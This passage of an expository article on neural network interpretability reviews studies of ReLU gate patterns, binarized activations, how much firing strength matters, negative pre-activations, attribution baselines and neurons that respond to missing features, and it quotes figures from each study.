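Small differences between patterns also compound along the paths. Suppose that, in each of the four layers, 80% of the neurons that are on for one image are also on for another. The second image then shares only about 41% of the first image's active paths (0.8⁴). Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved that, in extremely wide networks with fixed gates, this overlap and the similarity of the images together determine how training on one image affects the output for the other.

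### Freezing the gates and retraining the weights

The split suggests an experiment in which we keep the gates that a network has learned, throw away its weights, and measure how much of its accuracy can be recovered. Lakshminarayanan and Singh ran this experiment in four steps.

1. Train an ordinary ReLU network and freeze it.
2. Build a second network of the same shape with new random weights and no ReLUs of its own.
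3. For each image, run the frozen network and switch each neuron in the second network on or off to match.
4. Train the weights of the second network only.

The control used gates from an untrained network with random weights. The test used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adam and SGD are two common methods for adjusting weights during training.

| Task, network and method | Random gates | Learned gates | Ordinary network |
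|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with pooling, Adam | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | 64.86% | 71.40% | 72.43% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% |

In the best CIFAR-10 network, learned gates closed about 95% of the gap between random gates and ordinary training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that almost all the useful information is in the gates. The last row gives weaker support, since learned gates closed only about half of the gap. MNIST is an easy test, because even random gates reached 96% accuracy.

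They also froze gates from different stages of training. Gates taken after ten passes through the CIFAR-10 training images gave about 72% accuracy, and gates taken after sixty gave 79.43%. The patterns therefore kept improving after the tenth pass.

The experiment shows that the on/off pattern carries enough information for a new set of weights to classify images almost as well as the frozen network, although the second network also received the image itself and could have used the pixels as well as the gates. It doesn't show that weights are unimportant, because the frozen network must use all its trained weights to produce the gates for each new image.

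Lakshminarayanan and Singh removed this second source of information in a follow-up, *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality* (2021). They gave the second network a constant 1 in place of every pixel, so that only the gates differed between images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall significantly, even when they shuffled the four layers of gates into each of the 23 other possible orders. In this version they trained the gates and the weights together and let the gates take values between 0 and 1, so they could carry somewhat more information than a strict on/off pattern.

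These networks classify images from the gates alone, but in the small network one pattern could go with either answer, probably because it has so few neurons. Its three neurons divide the plane into seven regions, so very different inputs share a pattern. Thousands of neurons divide the input space so finely that the pattern nearly identifies the image, and a network trained on patterns can learn which ones belong to which class.

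### Reducing activations to zeros and ones

Two studies from 2014 tested the patterns more simply, by replacing activations with ones and zeros and measuring how much accuracy remained. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues recorded which of the 1,000 neurons in a network's last hidden layer were on for each MNIST image. To classify a new image, they found the training images with the most similar on/off patterns and chose the most common label among them. This method made 158 errors on 10,000 test images, compared with 161 for the network's own output.

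They also drew maps that placed images with similar patterns close together. The trained network's map had ten clusters, one per digit, while the map for the same layer of an untrained network had no visible structure. This partly answers the objection to the polytope lens, because both networks divide up the space of images but only the trained network's patterns grouped the digits.

The patterns lost more accuracy on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the vote was wrong for 43.63% of images, against 34.49% for the network itself. A vote based on the full activations was wrong for 37.54%, so the voting method accounts for about 3 of the 9 percentage points lost, and reducing activations to ones and zeros accounts for about 6. The neurons in this network compete in small groups, and a 1 marks the winner of a group. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, the correct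 class was missing from the top five guesses 20.38% of the time with patterns and 13.5% with the network's own output.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, compared the layers of a network trained on ImageNet. For each layer, they set every activation to 1 if it was above zero and to 0 otherwise, then trained a linear classifier on the result to recognise 20 kinds of object in another set of photographs. The scores are mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100.

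| Layer | Full activations | Ones and zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| 6 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| 7 (last hidden layer) | 74.1 | 73.7 |

Discarding the strength of the activations hardly changed the score in the last two layers, but it lowered the score by almost a third in the first layer. One reason may be that 87.5% of the activations in the first layer were above zero, so most labels were "on". That can't fully explain the losses, because the fifth layer still lost almost 5 points with only about 28% of its activations above zero. When Agrawal and colleagues used the fifth layer to locate objects within pictures, keeping only the on/off pattern lowered the score from 47.6 to 45.7.

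Both studies trained a new classifier on the ones and zeros. Neither fed them into the rest of the original network, whose weights had adapted to activations of many different sizes. If we did this in the small network, writing 1 for each neuron that is on, every input with h1 and h2 on and h3 off would get a score of 2.1, and the answer for (1.2, 1) would change from "no" to "yes". The studies show how much information about the image the pattern contains, rather than how much of that information the original network uses.

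### From the whole pattern to one neuron

None of these results shows that a single neuron's state is informative. One on/off state can divide images into at most two groups, so telling ten digits apart takes at least four neurons, even if each splits the digits perfectly. In the small network, no neuron's state determines the answer on its own, because the table of patterns contains both a "yes" and a "no" for each state of every neuron.

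Agrawal and colleagues measured how widely information was spread across the fifth layer's 256 filters, each of which is applied across the whole picture. Using the filters' full activations, they added filters in order of importance until a classifier reached 90% of the performance it had with all 256. Most classes required about 30 to 40 filters. Recognizing people required only 15, and a single filter was enough to reach half of the full performance for that class. Recognizing cows required 100.

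More recent theory gives a reason why neurons may be shared in this way. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied a ReLU network that had to name an object's properties. Some properties were always correct, while others depended on which of three contexts applied. They compared how the network learned with how networks built from linear pathways that switch on and off learned. In the closest match, each context-specific pathway was on in two contexts rather than just one, and produced some wrong properties that the other pathways cancelled out. Knowing that one of these pathways is on therefore leaves two contexts possible.

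Jarvis and colleagues found that sharing pathways like this lets the network learn faster, and that the tendency to share grew when they added more contexts or more layers. Their results show that a network can follow a tidy set of rules without giving each rule its own on/off unit. The tasks were small and artificial, so we can't tell from them how common such sharing is in large models.

### What changes in a language model

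In Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, the exact result still holds inside each MLP block. Once we know which neurons are on at a token, the block's output is a linear function of the vector that enters it. The model as a whole isn't linear in this way, because attention weights the other tokens by comparing vectors and applying softmax. These weights can change even if every neuron stays in the same state. The step that rescales each vector isn't linear either.

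With GELU or SiLU, even a single neuron is no longer linear while it is on, because it shrinks small positive pre-activations by a larger proportion than large ones. Black and colleagues suggest that "soft" polytopes, which have gradual boundaries, could extend their approach to such networks. But with soft boundaries, the on/off pattern no longer determines an exact formula, which is what made it so informative with ReLU.

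Gated neurons differ further from the ReLU case because they multiply two weighted sums of the same vector. The SwiGLU neuron from the previous section had a gate pre-activation of 2 and a second input of 3, which gave an activation of 5.28. Doubling the vector raises the two sums to 4 and 6, and the activation to about 23.6. The activation is more than four times as large, but the neuron's state hasn't changed, because both sums are positive before and after.

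## How much does the strength of a firing matter?

A neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector, so an activation of 8 adds forty times as much as an activation of 0.2. But weak activations are usually far more common. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on 1% of tokens and 0.2 on the rest. Strong activations then average 0.08 per token across the whole text and weak ones 0.198, so weak firings account for about 71% of what the neuron adds. Whether we can ignore them depends on how common they are in real networks, what triggers them, and how removing them changes the model's output.

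### Ranking images by activation

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They used ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They counted each filter as one neuron and used the average of its output map as the neuron's activation.

They set one neuron at a time to zero and ran the network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they calculated the neuron's impact:

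impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

Both changes are differences between the intact network and the network without the neuron, expressed as a fraction of the intact network's total over all the photographs. The impact is positive if the neuron improves the prediction. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the photographs by the neuron's activation and added up the impacts, ignoring their signs. If strength made no difference, the top 10% of photographs would account for 10% of the total impact.

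| Photographs with the highest activations | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% (1,000) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% (5,000) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% (25,000) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Strength matters for a single photograph. One in the top 0.2% by firing strength has, on average, more than seven times the impact of a typical photograph. But these photographs are so few that together they account for only 1.5% of the neuron's effect, while the half with the weakest firings accounts for more than a fifth. The effect is spread almost evenly across photographs in the first layer and is more concentrated in later layers.

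These numbers are a problem for tools that describe a neuron from its strongest examples. One such tool, MILAN, uses the top 15 images, which account for about a quarter of 1% of the average neuron's effect. This matters less for some neurons, whose weaker firings are fainter responses to the same thing. Neuron 140 in the last group of layers, for example, responds to birds at every strength, although the kind of bird changes. But neuron 136 fires most strongly at snow and skiing, and at lower strengths it responds to dogs and similar animals, which its strongest images don't reveal.

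### Describing the whole range

A neuron like this needs a description that covers weak firings as well. A method from 2023 cut each neuron's range into five parts and described each part separately, which produced 15 concepts per neuron. Oikarinen and Weng wanted something shorter, and proposed to write the activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w1 · P(concept 1) + w2 · P(concept 2) + … + constant

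P is the probability that the concept is present in the image. They called this a linear explanation and found it in three steps:

1. For each image, estimate the probability of every concept on a long list. These estimates come either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.
2. Find weights that predict the neuron's activation on all the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
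3. Add the most promising concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stop when another concept no longer improves the prediction enough.

For neurons in the last group of layers, the explanations averaged between four and five concepts. The explanation for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. If an image has a probability of 0.9 for "ski", 0.1 for "snowmobile" and 0 for "sled", these terms add up to about 2.6. The explanation therefore predicts how strongly the neuron will fire, without needing a threshold for "on".

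Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations on 10,000 other images, using a different version of SigLIP to estimate the probabilities. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. When a model from another family estimated the probabilities, the correlation fell to 0.30, so some of the advantage came from using two related models.

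In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured the change in the network's loss. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than always using the neuron's average scores 0. Linear explanations scored 0.07 and the best earlier method scored 0.02, so an explanation can partly track a neuron's activations and still be a poor substitute for the neuron. They acknowledge that better explanations or a better simulator would help, but believe much of the difficulty is that many neurons have no simple explanation.

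### Assigning concepts to ranges

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) propose that a single neuron can stand for several concepts, each with its own range of activations. Their "neurons" are entries in the vector that each layer of a language model passes on (the residual stream, in a transformer), not the neurons inside MLP blocks. Such entries tend to be harder to describe than MLP neurons. In the last layer of an image-recognition transformer, Oikarinen and Weng got a correlation of 0.35 for MLP neurons and 0.15 for entries in the residual stream.

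One of the datasets is AG-News, a collection of news stories about world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. For each entry and topic, Haider and colleagues calculated the average activation over stories on that topic and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the activations spread around the average. The topic's range is then:

average ± 2.5 × standard deviation

The activations for a single topic roughly followed a bell curve, so this range contains nearly 99% of them. The curves for different topics overlapped little for the entries with the strongest activations on a topic, and much more for entries with weaker activations.

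Entry 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B shows how the topics blend into each other. Stories near the middle of its science and technology range are about subjects such as microprocessors. At the upper end, the stories mix technology with business, as in one about Wi-Fi subscription plans. At the lower end, one story is about a genetic change that gave mice the endurance to run long distances.

To test whether the ranges matter to the model, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one topic at a time while leaving the others intact. They selected 30% of the entries in Llama's second-to-last layer, or 50% in the older models GPT-2 and BERT. They compared setting these entries to zero on every text with setting each one to zero only when its activation fell within the target topic's range. They also used DBPedia-14, a set of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories. The table shows how many percentage points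 of accuracy the models lost.

| Model and texts | Target topic, whole entry | Target topic, range only | Other topics, whole entry | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Restricting the change to a range also did less harm to the model's general abilities. Erasing AG-News topics from Llama raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.8 with whole entries, but only to 8.0 with ranges. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other topics. In GPT-2 on AG-News, however, the model's confidence on the other topics fell more with ranges (22 points) than with whole entries (16 points), even though its accuracy held up better with ranges.

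The two columns for the target topic are almost certain to match, because the range contains nearly all of that topic's activations and both methods therefore zero nearly the same activations on those texts. The evidence for ranges comes from the other topics, but it is harder to interpret because zeroing only a range changes fewer activations, which would reduce side effects even if the range had no particular meaning.

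The ranges are also wide. Suppose an entry's activations have the same standard deviation for two topics. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, about 93% of the second topic's activations fall within the first topic's range. The share is still 31% at three standard deviations apart, and it drops below 1% only at five. Llama's loss of 48 points on the other news topics suggests that many of its ranges overlap, so an activation inside the "sports" range is often weak evidence that the text is about sports.

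### Keeping only the strongest activations

In the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B described earlier, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 3,776 activations (92.2%) in each layer's chosen experts to zero at every token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

For a model with a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise would bring the loss to 2.058 and increase perplexity from about 7.4 to 7.8. This is a small increase for a change that removes more than 90% of the activations in those experts.

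Tigges and colleagues also found that a neuron has most of its influence at the two ends of its own range. From these results, they concluded that the stronger a firing is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely a short description can predict it.

But average loss is a poor guide to reasoning because it can hide failures at the few steps an answer depends on. Tigges and colleagues treat reasoning separately from loss, and restore reasoning with activations they call "double-negative".

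A double negative occurs when a SwiGLU neuron's gate is closed and its second input is negative, which makes the activation positive. This activation is usually small because a closed gate lets little through. With a second input of −3, for example, it is at most 0.84. Keeping only the largest activations therefore discards most double negatives, regardless of their effect on the model.

This could matter for the "again" neuron from GLUScope, since the activations that most clearly match its output vector are weak double negatives. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* also found that values that look like "off" states can be important, because setting only the negative pre-activations of a small group of neurons to zero badly damaged a model's grammar. Size is a good guide to what a model needs to predict ordinary text, but it can miss small activations that matter for a particular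 ability.

### The same test on 23 models

Tigges and colleagues' figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai ran a variant of the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons to keep, and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit. Six of the models were mixtures of experts. The other 17 were dense, meaning they have no router and use every neuron at every token.

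In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The share also fell with size in the other three dense families. But larger models have many more neurons, so they needed more of them at each token.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed | Growth in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 100× |
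| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 23× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 7× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 4× |

The falling share supports Tigges and colleagues' claim that a model can do without most of its weak activations. The number of active neurons matters more to someone who wants to explain an output by listing the neurons that were on. A list of 286,000 neurons for a single token is too long to read, even if every neuron on it has a clear meaning.

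Part of the increase may come from how inneratom-ai set the limit, which let each model's loss rise by 2.9%. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller rise. For example, a loss of 3 could rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2 by only 0.058. The larger models therefore probably had to stay closer to their original predictions, which takes more neurons.

All of a model's predictions together also require many more neurons than a single task does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for instance, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

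For Tigges and colleagues' own model, counting the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, as described earlier. The 18% overstates how many neurons the model needs, because it includes every neuron in the shared expert, even those that were barely active. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough. That is about 1.5 times the published 7.8%, but still well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3.

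Results like these also depend on the text that researchers use. In a reply to Tigges and colleagues, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original reasons for studying the internals of these models was to find unexpected harmful behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. If such behaviour is rare and depends on weak activations, removing them would hardly change the average loss on ordinary text. So we can't tell from a low loss whether we have removed the activations that safety researchers most need to see.

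### Why the results differ

Oikarinen and Weng seem to show that weak firings matter, and Tigges and colleagues seem to show that they don't, but the two tests rank different things. Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by how strongly one neuron fired, so a firing was strong if it was large for that neuron. In the keep-the-strongest test, Tigges and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they fired at one token, so a firing was strong if it was larger than most other neurons' firings at that token.

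These rankings can put the same neurons in opposite orders. For example, one neuron might have an activation of about 5 at every token, while another is usually at 0.1 but reaches 2 when a text mentions Paris. At a mention of Paris, the first neuron still has the higher activation, but only the second neuron's activation is unusual for it. So even if a model needs only a small share of its neurons at each token, some of those neurons may be firing at their usual strength.

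The studies also add up effects differently. Oikarinen and Weng ignored the sign of each impact, so a prediction that gets slightly worse and another that gets slightly better both add to the total. In an average loss, the two cancel out. To see how much difference this makes, suppose we test a neuron on 100 images and look only at the loss:

- On the 10 images with the strongest activations, removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.05 each.
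- On 45 of the others, removing it raises the loss by 0.01 each.
- On the remaining 45, removing it lowers the loss by 0.01 each.

If we ignore the signs, the strong firings account for 0.5 out of 1.4, or about 36%, which is close to the 31% that Oikarinen and Weng measured for the top tenth of images. If we keep the signs, the weak firings cancel exactly, and the strong ones account for the entire rise in loss. We could remove every weak firing without changing the average loss, although 90 predictions would change a little. Someone explaining one of those predictions can't rely on the average.

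Removing neurons together can also have a different effect from removing them one by one. The keep-the-strongest test sets 3,776 activations per layer to zero at once. If each of these moved a token's logit by 0.01 in a random direction, their combined effect would typically be about 0.6. If they all moved it in the same direction, the effect would be almost 38. The small rise in loss suggests that weak activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly cancel out or have very little effect, but we can't tell which from this test. If they cancel out, any one of them could still matter on its own.

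This doesn't resolve the disagreement about percentiles, because both studies rank each neuron's activations against its own. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to the 6% of its activations that their two thresholds mark as strong. In the other study, the top 10% of images accounted for only 39% of the effect even in the last layers of ResNet-50, where it was most concentrated.

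Some of this gap may come from how Oikarinen and Weng defined an activation. They averaged each neuron's map over the whole picture, which hides a strong response in one corner, much as averaging over a long text hides a peak on one word. Tigges and colleagues used a separate activation for every token, so their peaks stayed visible. Neurons in language models may also be more selective than those in image classifiers. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat Oikarinen and Weng's measurement on a language model, one token at a time, and calculate the totals with and without the signs.

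## Does a neuron that is "off" contribute nothing?

A neuron that counts as off can still affect the output. With GELU or SiLU, its gate value or activation is usually slightly below zero, and the model may use that small number. With ReLU, the activation is exactly zero, but the output can still depend on the neuron staying off.

### Removing only the negative values

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues tested whether language models use negative pre-activations. Their main experiments used three models with SwiGLU neurons: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They concentrated on a small group that they call Wasserstein neurons, which they picked out in four steps:

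1. Run the model on Wikipedia text and record each neuron's gate pre-activation at every token.
2. Shift and rescale each neuron's values so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
3. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between these values and a standard bell curve. This is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to form the bell curve.
4. Rank the neurons in each layer by this distance and take the top 1% or so.

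A neuron gets a high score if, for example, its values form several separate peaks. In the selected neurons, most of the unusual shape was in the negative values. These neurons also tend to give very different pre-activations to tokens with similar vectors.

Kong and colleagues then set the selected neurons' negative gate pre-activations to zero and left the positive ones untouched. Because SiLU(0) is 0, each of these neurons now added nothing when it was "off". Perplexity doubled when they did this to 2% of the neurons in each layer of Llama and Mistral, and to 5% in Qwen3, so the selected neurons had been contributing while "off". The same change to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

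To find out what kind of ability the models had lost, they compared the result with a change that did equal damage overall. They altered the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances in the same way, adding neurons until perplexity rose as much as it had with the top 1%. This took about 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen3.

They measured grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. Eight other tests cover science, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with an unweighted average for the eight other tests.

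| Model | Test | Intact model | Top 1% changed | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| | Eight other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| | Eight other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
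| | Eight other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

Changing the top 1% of neurons lowered Llama's and Mistral's TSE scores almost to chance, while the matched control slightly raised them. On the other tests, the control did more harm than changing the top 1%. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation because each change damages one ability more than the other change does. If the top 1% of neurons were more important for everything, changing them would have done more harm than the control on both kinds of test.

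The pattern is much weaker in Qwen3. Its TSE score fell by only 6 points, and the two changes did about equal harm on the other eight tests, with the control doing more damage on four and less on four. Qwen3's perplexity also rose less, so we would expect smaller losses, but that doesn't explain why the two changes did such similar harm. The evidence for a link between negative values and grammar therefore comes mainly from two models. Even in Llama, these values do more than support grammar, since removing them also lowered scores on the other tests by 4 points.

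### How a negative value can carry information

Negative pre-activations may help one neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a model that uses GELU, distinguish tokens with similar vectors. Kong and colleagues searched 1,000 pairs of tokens for those with similar vectors but very different pre-activations. The ten most strongly separated pairs consisted mostly of grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative. GELU gives different outputs for −3 and −1, for example, so the neuron's output can differ between two such tokens even though a threshold at zero would label it "off" for both.

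Llama used this kind of separation less; its most strongly separated pairs usually had one positive and one negative value. The intervention did more damage in layers with more pairs in which both values were negative, but Kong and colleagues treat this only as suggestive. Setting negative values to zero erases the differences within those pairs, so the correlation may come partly from the method.

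They also reversed the sign of SiLU's negative outputs. In the top 2% of Llama's neurons, this raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, far more than setting those outputs to zero did. They concluded that the sign itself matters, though part of the extra damage may occur because reversing an output's sign changes it twice as much as setting it to zero (−0.2 changes by 0.4 instead of 0.2). Setting the positive outputs to zero did more damage than setting the negative ones to zero, so these neurons still contribute more when their gates are open.

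Removing these negative values from a finished model shows that the model uses them, but not that it couldn't have learned to do without them. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so models that use it, such as OPT, must support grammar in some other way. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) found something similar for large positive gate values. Suppressing them harmed finished SwiGLU models, but models trained from the start with a gate that limits them performed almost as well as standard ones. The paper attributes this to training, which adapts a model to whatever gate it has.

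### When an exact zero decides the answer

On the input (2, 1.5), h3 is off in the small network from the first section, and the network outputs "yes" with a score of 2.15. Suppose h3's average activation over many inputs is 1. If we set h3 to that value here, the score would fall by 3 to −0.85, and the output would change to "no". So the "yes" depends on h3 being off, even though the earlier table gave h3 a contribution of 0.

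The two calculations compare h3 with different baselines, meaning the values we imagine the neurons would otherwise have had:

contribution = output weight × (activation − baseline activation)

With a baseline of zero, a neuron whose activation is zero contributes nothing by definition. The next table adds two baselines. The first is an assumed average activation of 1 for every neuron, and the second is each neuron's activation on the input (3, 3), which gets a "no".

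| Neuron | Activation on (2, 1.5) | Compared with zero | Compared with an average of 1 | Compared with (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| h2 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Baseline score | | 0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In each column, the contributions and the baseline score add up to 2.15. All the columns are correct, but they answer different questions. Compared with zero, h1 accounts for nearly the whole score. Compared with (3, 3), which doesn't get a "yes", (2, 1.5) gets one because h3 is off, even though h1 lowers the score.

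*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, a method built on such comparisons. The user chooses a reference input, and the method divides the difference between the model's outputs on the actual input and on the reference among the differences in the neurons' activations. The paper uses a blank image as the reference for handwritten digits. For DNA, it uses either the typical frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the sequence. To choose a reference, it advises asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

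Using a reference doesn't always give an off neuron a nonzero contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, points out that all reference activations are zero if the reference input and all the biases are zero. An off ReLU neuron then has the same activation as its reference, so its contribution is again zero.

### Why gradients miss neurons that are off

Many methods for explaining an output use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when we change something slightly. These methods can miss a ReLU neuron that is off. On the input (2, 1.5), h3's pre-activation is −0.5. Raising x2 by 0.01 brings it only to −0.49, so h3 stays at zero and the score changes only through h2.

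The gradient of the score with respect to x2 is therefore 0.1. Raising x2 from 1.5 to 2.5 turns h3 on along the way, and the score becomes 0.75, a "no". Extrapolating from the gradient would give 2.25, still a "yes".

Testing the inputs one at a time can fail as well. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example equivalent to this network:

- h = ReLU(1 − a − b)
- output = 1 − h

If a and b are both 1, h is off and the output is 1. A slight change to either input has no effect. Setting one input to 0 also has no effect, because the other is enough to keep h off. Setting both to 0 turns h on and lowers the output to 0. With (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT attributes an increase of 1 in the output to h falling from 1 to 0.

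Gradients can still be useful if we combine them with a baseline. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the neurons behind particular tasks with a method called attribution patching. It runs the model on an original input and an alternative one, and scores each neuron as follows:

score = (original activation − alternative activation) × gradient

Here, the gradient is the rate at which the model's prediction changes with the neuron's activation. For h3, with (3, 3) as the alternative, the score is (0 − 2) × (−3) = 6, as in the table. The calculation works because it takes the gradient with respect to the activation, after ReLU. The gradient with respect to the pre-activation would be zero, and so would the score.

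This estimate is exact in the small network because the score changes linearly with h3's activation. In a language model, later layers can make that relationship nonlinear. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from these later layers rather than from the neuron's own activation function. Correcting only for the activation function produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They propose estimating the effect of the whole network's nonlinearity and comparing it with the original attribution score. If the two are about the same size, the attribution score could even have the wrong sign.

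### Neurons that respond to what is missing

The small network's "yes" depends on h1 being on and h3 being off. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a general way for a network to use the absence of something. The neuron that responds to the absence needs a positive input to turn it on and a negative weight from another neuron that detects the thing. The paper says a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation.

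This definition distinguishes a neuron that is off because something in the input suppresses it from one that is off because nothing turns it on. ReLU outputs zero in both cases, so Hesse and colleagues look at values before the activation function. They search for the image patches that push a neuron's pre-activation lowest, whereas most tools look for those that push it highest.

To test whether such patches suppress neurons, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in a network's last hidden layers and pasted a patch into a random corner of each image. In the image classifier VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94. Random patches lowered it only to 2.68, so covering part of the picture explains little of the drop. In ResNet-50, the average fell from 0.18 to 0.03, while random patches lowered it to 0.16. The effect was less clear in a vision transformer,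 where the average fell from −0.14 to −0.24, and random patches lowered it to −0.18.

They also tested an older method that describes a neuron as "not X" if it tends to be off where X appears. Pasting in X lowered the activations barely more than pasting in a random patch did. So observing that a neuron is off is not enough to show that something turned it off.

Hesse and colleagues found that important neurons in ResNet-50 often responded both to features of one class and to the absence of features of a similar class. For example, a neuron that helped recognise Border Collies was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. They illustrated this with selected examples and didn't measure how common the pattern was.

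Standard explanations seldom reveal such a rule, because a picture of a Border Collie contains no Leonberger to highlight. Hesse and colleagues therefore also calculate what affects the "Border Collie" score on pictures of other things. If the network relies on the absence of Leonberger features, those features lower the score in pictures where they appear.

They showed why this matters with photographs of skin lesions. In their training data, every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it and no malignant one did. They trained a network with a penalty for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It still classified only 17% of malignant lesions correctly when a patch appeared beside them, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When they penalised that rule as well, the figure rose to 43%. On images without patches, average accuracy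 rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data.

Language models may have similar neurons. Gerstner and Schütze describe one in OLMo-7B that promotes the word "these". It appears to fire when the model is leaning towards words such as "today" or "nowadays" but not yet towards "these", which could begin "these days". Its "on" state therefore depends partly on something being absent. Gerstner and Schütze inferred this from the neuron's weights and example texts, and did not test it by changing the input.

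### Finding the silent neurons that matter

Most neurons in a ReLU network can be off on a given input, and most of those probably have no bearing on the answer. Szymanski and colleagues looked for useful information in all the off neurons together. For each one, they calculated which changes to the image would push it further from turning on. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to neurons that were far below their threshold and to neurons that were often on for other images.

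For handwritten digits, the averages highlighted both the strokes and the black outline around them. To check this, Szymanski and colleagues added noise to the background. Accuracy was over 99% on clean images. It fell to 87% when they kept a three-pixel outline around the digit clean, and to 32% when the noise came up to the strokes. When they instead kept the same number of pixels clean at the edge of the picture, accuracy was 45%. The network therefore relied on the absence of ink around a digit. However, the noise also affected neurons that were on, so the test doesn't isolate the contribution of those that were off.

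The same problem affects methods that replace neurons with other units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a language model's MLP blocks with a second model built from tens of millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and diagrammed how the active features led to an output. The model has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a question mentions a familiar name. This suppression helps explain why the model makes up facts, but the diagrams leave it out because they show only features that were on, and the "can't answer" features were off.

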